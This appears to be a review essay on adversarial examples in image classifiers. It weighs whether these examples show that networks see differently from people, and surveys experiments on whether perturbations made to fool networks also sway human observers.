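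This test avoids two of the main problems with the norm ball. The rules of Go define exactly which moves an attacker may make, and the final score shows who won, so nobody has to assume that the correct label is unchanged. The result also counters the suspicion that adversarial failures come from unrealistic control over pixels, since every move was legal and a person could play it. KataGo had beaten strong opponents in ordinary play, but those wins did not reveal the weakness.

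In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three ways to defend Go AIs against adversarial attacks, including repeated adversarial training and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

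## The argument from human perceptual invariance

A network labels the altered panda a gibbon, while a person looking at the same picture still sees a panda. Many researchers conclude that the network doesn't see pictures as people do. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, for example, take such confident errors to suggest that people and current networks classify images in fundamentally different ways. Written out in steps, the argument is:

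1. When someone perturbs an image slightly, people still put it in the same category.
2. Networks change their answers to the same images.
3. A system that sees as people do, or that deserves the same trust, would keep its answer whenever people keep theirs.
4. These networks therefore don't see as people do, and don't deserve the same trust.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the third premise makes two claims, one about resemblance to human vision and one about trust. A system could process images very differently from people and still be trustworthy.

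### Noticing a change and keeping the category

Perceptual invariance means that an observer puts an image in the same category before and after a change to it, whether or not the change is visible. For example, someone may see faint specks all over a photograph of a dog and still call it a dog.

The argument requires only that people put the altered input in the same category, even if they notice the change. If adversarial changes had to be invisible, nobody could make an adversarial example for a person, because changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, quotes this point from Elsayed and colleagues. Requiring invisibility would make the first premise true whatever human vision was like.

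A perturbation can also affect people's perception without changing their answers. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the predominant signal in an altered image, which is what the original photograph shows, from the subordinate signal that the perturbation adds. In ordinary viewing, the predominant signal is strong enough to determine people's answers.

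For example, suppose a viewer's evidence for "cat" over "dog" varies between looks with a standard deviation of 1, and the viewer says "cat" whenever the evidence is above zero. A perturbation lowers the average evidence by 0.5.

| Viewing | Average evidence for "cat" | Errors before the perturbation | Errors after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, long look | 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% |
| Brief glimpse | 0.5 | 31% | 50% |

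The perturbation has the same effect on the evidence in both rows. An experimenter who ran 100 trials with clear pictures could easily see no errors and conclude that the perturbation had no effect. A perturbation can therefore bias people slightly towards the network's answer without changing the category they choose.

### Perturbations made for another system

The usual comparison treats the network and the person differently. Write $F$ for the network's answer, $H$ for the person's, and $\delta_F$ for the perturbation that a search found for the network. Researchers then compare

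$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x+\delta)=y\big]\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbf{1}\big[H(x+\delta_F)=y\big].$$

The network is tested on the worst perturbation in the ball, or the worst that anyone could find, while the person sees only one perturbation from the same ball, chosen for its effect on the network. The person's worst-case score can't be higher than their score on that one, and nobody has measured it. Networks also score higher on perturbations made for a different network, as Mądry and colleagues found with transferred attacks.

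Researchers can partly repair the argument by comparing people with a second network that was not used to find the perturbations, so that both are tested on perturbations made for a different target. If these often fool the second network and rarely fool people, the two networks share a weakness that people lack or have to a much smaller degree. This argument is better but still limited, because the two networks have usually been trained on similar photographs and use the same building blocks. Perturbations can also transfer poorly between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues' smallest ones did.

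The first premise also has exceptions. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of images that people misread after a change of at most 8/255, even though the attack had targeted a network.

People's tolerance of random noise doesn't establish that they would tolerate every change an adversary could make within the same budget as a model's attacker. If someone correctly names 3,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 photograph, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, we can be 95% confident that their error rate is below 0.1%. If their decision boundary were flat, the nearest error would then be at least 0.31 away in L2. The 8/255 budget allows changes as long as 1.74, and ruling out errors within that distance by the same test would require an error rate below about one in $10^{67}$. Heavier noise would reduce the number of copies needed, but people make mistakes in heavy noise.

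### A white-box attack on a person

Suppose scientists had a perfect simulation of one person's visual system, from the light on the retina to the spoken answer. They could then run projected gradient descent on it, starting from a photograph of a cat and taking a thousand steps along the gradient of the person's tendency to say "dog". Because the eyes move and neurons respond a little differently each time, they would have to average the gradients over many simulated looks.

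If the search found nothing within the budget, however long it ran, that would be good evidence that human vision is robust in a way that networks are not.

It might instead find a change that makes the cat look like a dog to everyone. This would show that people's answers can change within the budget, but it's doubtful that those people would be making a mistake. If the correct label is whatever people see, the label has changed too.

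The search might instead find a pattern that makes this one person say "dog" while everybody else still sees a cat. That would be a full human adversarial example, closely matching what happens to networks. To call the answer wrong, we need a standard other than the person's own judgement at that moment, such as other viewers' judgement, the same viewer's judgement with more time, or the animal that was photographed.

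No one can run this attack today. Estimating a gradient from a person's answers alone would take at least one trial per pixel value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. At two seconds per answer, a hundred steps would take a week of nonstop trials. Even then, changing one value would almost never change the answer, so most trials would provide no information. The closest attempt is by Yuan and colleagues, as described by Veerabadran and colleagues. Yuan's team fitted a network to neurons in macaques, used it as a stand-in for the brain, and made plainly visible changes that swayed both monkeys and people.

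Borji rejects the comparison with human blind spots, arguing that visual illusions take great skill to design, whereas a single gradient step often fools a network. But the people who design illusions have no gradient to follow, which partly explains the difference in effort. His observation that human vision copes far better with ordinary object recognition is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on access to gradients.

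Finding human adversarial examples wouldn't show that people and networks are alike. Ford and colleagues' argument from errors in noise suggests that such examples probably exist, but as Veerabadran and colleagues point out, that doesn't mean the same images fool both people and networks.

### What a wrong answer shows

Networks do give these wrong answers, but it is less clear what the errors show about what the networks have learned. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies an old distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A system can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because something else stops it from showing that knowledge.

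Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But babies also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them an object that seems to float in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Other differences survive a fairer test. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim with sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.)

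Firestone points to several constraints on image classifiers, including that an ImageNet network has to assign one of a thousand labels. It has no label for "a dog with noise on it" or "nothing I recognise". This matters a great deal for images that look like abstract patterns. If a network labels some striped bars "crossword puzzle", that may only be the closest label available, and a person limited to the same list might choose it too.

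The fixed list of labels explains the panda error much less well. "Panda" was on the list, and the network had returned it before the perturbation, so a network that recognized a panda with noise on it could have returned "panda" again. Firestone suggests comparing ranked lists of answers, since one person may call Michelangelo's *David* a man and another may call it marble without seeing it differently. But a confidence of 99.3% in "gibbon" leaves at most 0.7% for "panda". These percentages exaggerate the gap, because networks usually rescale their raw scores exponentially. With two candidates, a lead of 5 in the raw scores is enough to give one of them 99.3%, but the network still scored the wrong label above the right one.

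A network also receives every pixel value exactly, whereas a display may round away a very faint perturbation before a person sees it, and the eye blurs whatever remains. Firestone argues that a perturbation people never receive reveals nothing about how their minds process it. This is right when the display removes the perturbation completely, but it explains less at 8/255, where people can usually spot the perturbation and still name the object.

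Elsayed and colleagues tested how much the eye matters by placing a model of the retina in front of their networks before attacking them. According to Firestone, the perturbations that still worked also looked dog-like to people. The eye therefore accounts for some of the difference between people and networks, but that is little reason to discount the difference when deciding whether to trust a network. A driver who ignores a perturbation because of the limits of the retina is just as safe as one who ignores it for any other reason.

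The way researchers choose images can also create a difference between people and networks. Ullman and colleagues cut photographs down to the smallest patches that people could recognise. When the patches were made slightly smaller, people's accuracy fell sharply while networks' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested that people rely on discrete features and networks don't. Funke and colleagues then used a network's responses to choose the patches, and the network's accuracy also fell sharply. In the adversarial test, researchers choose images by their effect on the network and then show them to people, so we should expect the network to look worse.

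Firestone's example of a difference that survives such checks doesn't involve an attack. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and sharper eyesight can't explain why people did better. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that later networks could do the task on images very similar to their training images but often failed when the shapes looked different from those in training.

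### Whether people set the standard

Even a fair test would not settle the third premise. Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network on relabelled images, hold that a feature is non-robust only relative to the changes that people consider irrelevant. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the result underlines "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models." If so, networks process images differently from people, but not necessarily wrongly.

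The philosopher Cameron Buckner connects this with a puzzle about induction. Every emerald examined so far is green. It is also "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. W. V. Quine proposed that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out properties like green, because tracking them helped their ancestors survive.

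Buckner (2020) observes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that this gives us some reason to trust our own sense of similarity but doesn't rule out other useful patterns. It also suggests that we should trust that sense more for telling animals apart, which our ancestors had to do, than for predicting how proteins fold, which they never had to do. In its first contest, the network AlphaFold beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins. If it relied on patterns that people can't grasp, our failure to grasp them would be a poor reason to discard them.

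A pattern can also predict well and still mislead. Buckner adds artefacts as a third possibility alongside real patterns in the world and random noise. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with what it measures. One of his examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers can approximate a signal that jumps between −1 and 1 by adding sine waves:

$$S_n(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

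Next to each jump, the sum overshoots, peaking at about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump without removing it. The peak locates the jump well but overstates the signal's height. Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) describes how the overshoot helps a doctor timing a heartbeat but could cause serious errors for one reading a voltage to set a pacemaker.

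The patterns that networks use could be artefacts of this kind, or they could be real patterns that people miss. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may contain contrasts that are obvious to them. Two species could look identical to people but differ in a colour that only birds can see. A classifier whose camera recorded that colour would tell the species apart better than any person could. An attacker could change its answer by altering only that colour, and people would see no difference. The classifier would then fail the test of human invariance because it relied on a real difference that people can't see.

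Buckner suggests looking for the same patterns with many different kinds of model, since a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one. This helps only if the models are really different, and most image networks have a lot in common.

Buckner also argues that adversarial examples usually have no ground truth, because they are artificial and no fact settles what they "really" show. This is plausible for an image that a program built from static, but less convincing for a perturbed photograph of a panda, because slightly changing the file does not change what was photographed.

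Borji similarly says that a model should match the correct answer, which experts or physical measurements can supply, rather than the average person's answer. These two standards nearly coincide for everyday photographs. The categories in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are human categories, and people checked the labels, so a network that disagrees with a stable human judgement is usually wrong. Where a laboratory test determines the answer, however, stable human judgements may be wrong.

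### Networks as models of human vision

Bowers and colleagues dispute the claim, made by some neuroscientists, that deep networks are the best current models of how people recognise objects. Their case goes well beyond adversarial examples. They object that researchers mostly score networks on how well they predict people's errors or brain activity over large, varied sets of images. In photographs, a face differs from a chair in shape, colour and texture all at once, so a network can predict the responses well while using different features from people. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments that change one property at a time, and they conclude that networks explain almost no findings from the psychology of vision.

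In one of their examples, people learned a figure made of connected lines and then saw two altered versions. The first moved a line from above its neighbour to below it, and the second changed the pixels more but kept the relations between the parts the same. People often mistook the second version for the original but rarely the first, while networks mistook both. This is an invariance failure, since the network's answer stays the same where people's answers change. It is also better evidence of a difference in perception than the panda, because nobody used the network's gradients to choose the figures and the experiment identifies the property that the network is insensitive to.

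In commentaries in the same journal, some researchers objected that these failures don't show that deep networks are unable in principle to do such tasks. Networks used to do badly on distorted images, and some now match or beat people on many distortions. Some newer networks also rely on shape about as much as people do, whereas earlier ones relied on texture. These are good reasons not to treat a failure from 2018 as a permanent limit. But Bowers and colleagues' main claim is about current networks, and they note that even large networks that do well on degraded images make different kinds of errors from people.

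The dispute was still going in 2026, when *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* quoted the group's complaint that peer review rewards studies which highlight similarities between networks and people. Firestone's warning to the other side concerns Brain-Score, a popular benchmark that rates how closely a network matches human behaviour and brain recordings. He thinks a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score despite having a human brain.

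A network that fails under adversarial attack can still be useful for vision research, for example by predicting how certain neurons respond to ordinary photographs. But its failures count against the stronger claim that it recognises objects by the same process as people, unless a difference in how the network and people were tested explains them.

### The conditions of a fair comparison

The two versions of the argument need different tests. To decide whether to trust a network, we should compare whole systems as people will use them, such as a driver with ordinary eyesight and a camera system with its own sensors. Giving the network an artificial retina or the driver a fixed list of answers would hide differences that matter on the road. To find out whether a network sees the way people do, we have to remove every difference in the test that could by itself produce different answers.

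| Condition | What could otherwise explain the difference | A fairer test |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | People name what they see, while the network predicts a dataset's label | Give people examples of how the dataset uses each label |
| Same response options | Only people can describe the noise or decline to answer | Give both the same list, or compare their ranked answers |
| Matched access | The attacker used the network's gradients | Test people and a second network on perturbations made for a third system |
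| Matched viewing | The screen, the eye or the viewing time | Filter the network's input like a retina, and limit how long people look |
| Matched budget | One system faced larger changes than the other | Show both the same altered images at several sizes |

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, also stress that people and models should do the same task. Researchers must also test real people instead of assuming that people would get everything right. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". This matters on CIFAR-10 because Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers misread some of the unaltered images too.

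Even a shared list of answers can bias the comparison, because people can seem more like the network than they are if the wrong options are all easy to rule out. Dujmović and colleagues found that people agreed much less with a network about abstract patterns when the wrong options had similar colours or shapes to the pattern.

Short viewing times are also a compromise. Most image classifiers process a picture in a single pass, whereas a person can look again and think about it. A brief glimpse limits this, so it may be closer to what a network does. But it also makes people less accurate in general, so the experimenter needs to know how often they would misclassify the unaltered image, or one with an equally large change that isn't aimed at any category.

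Perturbations with the same budget may not be equally visible, because the visibility of a change of 8/255 depends on the screen, the viewing distance and how much the experimenter has enlarged the picture. With a robustness curve for each system, we can see whether people and networks fail in the same way at different perturbation sizes, or whether people keep choosing the right category until the perturbation covers the object.

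## Whether perturbations that fool models also sway people

Perturbations often transfer from one network to another. Since 2018, several teams have tested whether they also transfer to people, with very different results. In one experiment, people chose the picture that the network favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In another, about 90% of people's answers fell outside the original category. Most of the difference comes from which network the researchers attacked to make the images.

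### A glimpse of a cat

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, because a slight bias is easiest to detect when people are already making mistakes. Ten random high-contrast patterns immediately followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds, to interrupt further processing. The 38 participants sat 61 cm from the screen and pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

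The team made the perturbations by attacking ten ImageNet networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They kept only the images that fooled all ten. The L∞ budget was 32/255, eight times the usual budget for ImageNet. They wanted people to be able to notice the change on the screen but still recognise the object if they had time to look.

If people made more errors on these images, the reason could be that noise makes a picture harder to see. The team therefore also tested versions of each kind of picture in which they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it. A flipped perturbation contains the same changes in different places, so it has the same size in every norm and much the same texture, but lines that the attack had placed along a cat's ear now fall on the carpet. Two networks not used to create the perturbations classified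 85% to 95% of the flipped images correctly, depending on the category pair, but only 6% to 17% of the unflipped ones.

People also did worse with the unflipped perturbations, but not by much. Their accuracy was lower than with flipped perturbations in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one participant working on one category pair. Veerabadran and colleagues published the same data again in 2023 and estimated that errors rose by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The two networks' accuracy fell by between 72 and 89 points.

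The flipped control has a weakness, because an unflipped perturbation may cover the features that distinguish a cat from a dog while the flipped copy covers something unimportant. Veerabadran and colleagues raised this possibility themselves and reran the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the unflipped perturbations and 8.9% with the control, a difference about as large as the one after a brief glimpse. Hidden features may therefore account for part of the original result. The finding also qualifies the claim by Elsayed and colleagues that unhurried viewers still see the original object. That claim is right for most of the images, but Elsayed and colleagues supported it only with an invitation to look at the figures and a survey of 13 people about one picture.

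Another of their tests avoids this problem. They took a picture from neither category, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards "dog" with a slightly larger budget of 40/255, and asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to choose "dog" over "cat". People chose the targeted answer more than half the time for all three category pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones. This is the study's best evidence that the perturbations pull people towards a particular category rather than just confusing them.

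Elsayed and colleagues noticed that many of the perturbations break up an object's edges, add new edges, or change its texture, but they didn't test how the perturbations work. They were also unsure why having more time helps people resist them. The brain has many feedback connections that the attacked networks lack, and these may correct a mistaken first impression. Or people with plenty of time may be just as vulnerable to other perturbations, which an attack on such networks doesn't find.

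### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers with no time limit. The first four experiments used 48 abstract patterns rather than altered photographs. An evolutionary algorithm had modified the patterns until AlexNet confidently classified them as bagels, pinwheels and so on. No perturbation budget applies to such patterns, since there is no original image. Later experiments used coloured static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading textures.

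About 200 people took part in each experiment except the last, which had 400. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate how often people matched it.

| Pictures and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
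| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: eight pictures for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: the nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Noise in one corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

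The two measures differ most in the experiments with 48 labels. A person counted as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on at least two of the 48 patterns, and half of those who matched it exactly once also counted. Under this rule, 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing if everyone had guessed at random. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the machine on even half of the patterns. Still, 10% agreement is almost five times what guessing would give, so people clearly saw something in the pictures that the network had also used.

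Dujmović and colleagues traced much of the agreement to a few patterns. One that AlexNet called a chain-link fence really does look like one. On 21 of the 48 patterns, people did no better than chance. They then ran five experiments of their own, each with 200 people online and no time limit:

- With three random wrong labels beside the network's label, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted the pattern's colours or shapes, this fell to 28.5%, and guessing would have given 25%.
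- For each of ten categories, the team compared the pattern that people had found most like it with the one they had found least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets, but people matched it far above chance on the first and below chance on the second.
- With ten labels to choose from, people matched a network trained on photographs about 26% of the time. For patterns made to fool a network trained on MNIST digits, agreement was close to the 10% that guessing would give.
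- The team made its own static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until a network was more than 99% confident. People matched the network at chance level, and not one image did significantly better.
- Finally, they used 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. With competing labels that fitted the pattern's appearance, people chose the networks' label less often than chance.

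Chance isn't a neutral standard for the last result, because the experimenters picked attractive wrong answers. If a pattern looks more like a lighter than a volcano, people should choose "lighter". The comparison is still informative because the networks had the same competing labels among their thousand options and gave a different label with high confidence. For these patterns, two networks agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

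The results for static also depend heavily on the method. People did well above chance on the static that Zhou and Firestone used, in which a close look often reveals a small object near the centre, but they performed at chance on static made using gradients. Neither result can be generalized to all adversarial images.

People who can guess a machine's answer haven't necessarily been fooled by the picture. Zhou and Firestone accept this, and compare it to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is a dog. They argue that a network can't make that distinction because it has to pick a label. They also doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda image, even with "gibbon" offered as a choice. Their experiments show that people can detect some of the features that networks rely on, and the replies by Dujmović and colleagues show that those features are rarely enough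 for a person to name the same object as the network. Whether a faint change to a photograph affects what people see is a separate question.

### Two pictures side by side

Veerabadran and colleagues studied faint changes without limiting viewing time. They showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, and asked which looked more like a cat. Because the underlying photograph is the same in both copies, participants can't choose based on the photograph alone, so even a weak influence of the perturbation could show. The perturbations came from an attack on six networks at once, with L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Each participant answered 104 questions, including eight with an obvious answer to catch people who weren't paying attention.

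| Pair of images | People | Choices above 50% in the predicted direction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One made more like its own category, one made less like it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| One pushed towards a wrong category, one with the same perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Each pushed towards a different wrong category | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, the attack may simply have sharpened one copy and blurred the other. The second has a stricter flipped control because it mirrors the perturbation left to right, and the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. But people might choose by how distorted a copy looks, and a perturbation that follows the picture's contours may be easier or harder to see than its mirror image.

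The third design has no flipped control and doesn't need one, because the team asked about each of two target categories using the same pairs. Someone who always picked the sharper copy, or the more distorted one, would give the same answer to both questions and score 50%. People's answers changed with the question, so they must have responded to something specific to each category. However, "Which of these two omelettes looks more like a cat?" is an odd question, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

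In this third experiment, with a budget of only 2/255, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that the team had not used to make the perturbations made it on 85.3%. If we assume, as in the earlier example of a brief glimpse, that the evidence varies with a standard deviation of 1, the perturbation shifted it by 0.05 for people and by 1.05 for the network. Inattention explains very little of that gap, because even if people had answered a fifth of the questions at random, their rate on the others would have been only 52.5%.

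The effect is too small to show up in a single participant. Over a hundred questions, the average person would agree with the network two more times than expected by chance. But the bias was statistically reliable at 2/255 in all three experiments, and it grew with the perturbation budget. The team found no sign that a few unusual images had produced it. The perturbations sway close comparisons but rarely change what people say a picture shows. When people had to name a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

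People apparently respond, though very weakly, to some of the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues claim only networks use. However, this attack had an unusual requirement: it had to keep working when the program rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees, shrank it to as little as half its width, or shifted it by up to a quarter of its width. That requirement probably favours coarse patterns, which are easier for people to see than the finest ones. An attack on one network without this requirement might have had even less effect.

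The team also tested whether a network has to resemble the brain for its perturbations to sway people. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, is loosely modelled on the visual system. A self-attention network compares distant parts of an image directly and has no such origin. People made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time with convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with self-attention ones, a difference that may be due to chance. When 396 people compared the two kinds side by side at 16/255, they found the self-attention images more like the target, by a margin of 10 to 13 points. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edges.

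Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle regularities in photographs, and that this isn't mainly because their internal structures are similar. That seems the best reading, since the network less like the brain predicted people's responses at least as well as the more brain-like one. Adding an artificial retina to the networks also made no clear difference, although Elsayed and colleagues had suspected it would be important.

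### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The perturbations described so far came from standard networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared such perturbations with ones from adversarially trained networks. (The NeurIPS version has a different title.) They used four ResNet-50 networks, one standard and three trained against L2 changes of up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively.

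The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards. They then chose from nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. A few extra trials showed a plain blue circle or triangle. Anyone who got those wrong was probably pressing buttons at random, so the team used these trials to correct each person's results for random answers.

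Perturbations from the standard network hardly affected people. With perturbations of L2 length 30 from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose that category 60% of the time. Random guessing would select it about 11% of the time, and a person who clearly sees a dog will choose "crab" less often than that. With targeted perturbations from the standard network, people always chose the target category less than 10% of the time.

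The length of the change can't explain this, because the standard network's perturbations had the same limit. Blending in a random photograph of the target category, up to the same length, had no effect either. The attack also worked on pictures unlike those in the training data. People chose the target 55% of the time when the attack started from arbitrary internet photographs and 70% when it started from random noise, although the images made from noise didn't look convincing for some targets.

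Increasing viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. This bears on the question Elsayed and colleagues left open, because if extra time made people immune to adversarial perturbations in general, it should have helped here too. It seems more likely that attacks on standard networks mostly find perturbations that people can resist, but that there are others they can't. However, 800 milliseconds is still short, and the experiment didn't test unlimited viewing.

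Gaziv and colleagues also made one of the fairest comparisons between people and networks. They trained a second copy of each network from a different random start and tested it on perturbations made for the first, so that the copy, like the people, faced perturbations that weren't computed from its own gradients. With standard networks, the copy failed on perturbations that barely changed people's answers. With the network trained at 3, the gap was much smaller, but changing the same share of answers still took a perturbation about twice as long for people as for the copy.

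The match with people seems to be best at an intermediate adversarial training budget, at least for this one design. Perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 1 swayed people less, and those from the network trained with a budget of 10 had to be somewhat larger for the same effect. Networks trained against L∞ changes also gave significantly weaker control over people's answers than those trained against L2 changes.

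It is harder to say that these people made mistakes, because a picture that most viewers call a crab at every viewing time tried may have become a picture of a crab. An L2 length of 30 is large enough for that, since Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of length 19. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where people's categories end than about human error. It shows that fairly small changes can turn many photographs into pictures of something else, as the people who relabelled attacked CIFAR-10 images had also found. It also shows that an adversarially trained network can find such changes.

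The team had presumed that people are stable under L2 changes of up to 30, because random noise of that size doesn't disturb recognition. The results show that tolerating random noise says little about how people or networks respond to deliberately chosen changes.

### One unit for every budget

The budgets in these experiments are hard to compare because some are in L∞ and others in L2. A common unit is the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per pixel value. It equals the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. On the 224-by-224 images that Gaziv and colleagues used, an L2 length of 30 is a root-mean-square change of about 20 grey levels out of 255, and their training budget of 3 is about 2 levels. An L∞ budget gives only an upper limit on the root-mean-square change.

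| Experiment | Stated budget | Root-mean-square change (of 255) | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, two wrong categories | L∞ of 2 | up to 2 | unlimited | 52% predicted choices (chance 50%) |
| Elsayed and colleagues, two labels | L∞ of 32 | up to 32 | 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| Gaziv and colleagues, standard network | L2 of 30 | about 20 | 200 ms | target chosen less than 10% of the time |
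| Gaziv and colleagues, adversarially trained network | L2 of 30 | about 20 | 200 ms | 90% left the category, 60% chose the target |

A "small" change means something different in each study. A change of 2 levels is hard to notice. Elsayed and colleagues chose 32 so that people would notice the change but still recognise the object. Gaziv and colleagues consider 30 small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. It is large by the standard of most robustness tests, since the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 permits at most 4 levels.

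The common unit also doesn't show how an attack distributes its changes across pixels. An L2 length of 30 is enough to turn a 17-by-17-pixel square from black to white, which no L∞ limit in the table allows.

The size of the change doesn't explain the results. Elsayed and colleagues allowed a larger average change than Gaziv and colleagues did and found a far weaker effect. Their experiments also differ in task, viewing time and masking pattern, so that comparison is weak evidence by itself. The last two rows give a better comparison because they have the same length limit, task and viewing time, and differ only in the attacked network.

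Perturbations from standard networks swayed people in the studies in the first two rows but apparently not in the third, and two differences in method likely explain why. Gaziv and colleagues attacked a single network, while the other teams attacked six or ten together. In an informal check on one cat picture, Elsayed and colleagues found that it looked less like the targeted dog as they reduced the number of networks from ten to one. Gaziv and colleagues also had people choose among nine labels, a test that is much less sensitive than a choice between two nearly identical pictures and would easily miss a bias of two points.

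### Neurons and models of brain responses

A perturbation could affect the brain without changing anyone's answer, and a few teams have looked for such effects directly. Han and colleagues (2019) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Han's team found that early visual areas of the human brain represent adversarial perturbations differently from Gaussian noise. This difference is necessary for the perturbations to influence behaviour in a way that noise doesn't, but it isn't sufficient, because later stages of processing could discard it.

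Guo and colleagues (2022) compared units in networks with recordings from the primate visual system. According to Gaziv and colleagues' summary, units deep in adversarially trained networks were about as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as biological recording sites at the corresponding stage. The networks also helped identify very small image changes to which the biological sites were unexpectedly sensitive. Tiny chosen perturbations can therefore affect individual sites in a real brain, but the brain may still reach a stable decision by combining many neurons, so that a disturbance in a few of them doesn't alter the result.

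Later work tries to use this sensitivity to control brain activity. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, mention a 2025 study by Gaziv and others that used adversarially trained models, fitted to neural data, to design visible changes that drive brain responses. Yuan and colleagues took a similar approach in their earlier work with macaque neurons.

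McNeal and Ratan Murty themselves measured no new brain responses. They attacked models of the brain. Such a model feeds a picture to a trained network and predicts the response at each point in a brain scan from a weighted sum of the network's activations. The team fitted the weights to existing scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 pictures three times, and concentrated on areas that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. If $\hat r_i(x)$ is the predicted response at point $i$ to picture $x$, the sensitivity of the model there is

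$$s_i=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|\hat r_i(x+\delta)-\hat r_i(x)\big|.$$

Models built on 14 networks and several adversarially trained ones all predicted the real scans about equally well, but they differed greatly in their sensitivity to perturbations. At an L2 budget of 5, which a small pilot experiment suggested people can't detect, a well-chosen perturbation could push a predicted response far outside its normal range. The same perturbation had little or no effect when shuffled. Models built on adversarially trained networks were much less sensitive.

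The team treats a large jump after an invisible change as a sign that the model isn't like the brain. This is plausible for the most extreme jumps, but nobody scanned people looking at these images, and the team acknowledges that it's unknown how such targeted noise affects real brain responses. Guo and colleagues' recordings showed that real neurons were more sensitive than expected, which is a reason for caution. People can also respond to a change without being able to point it out.

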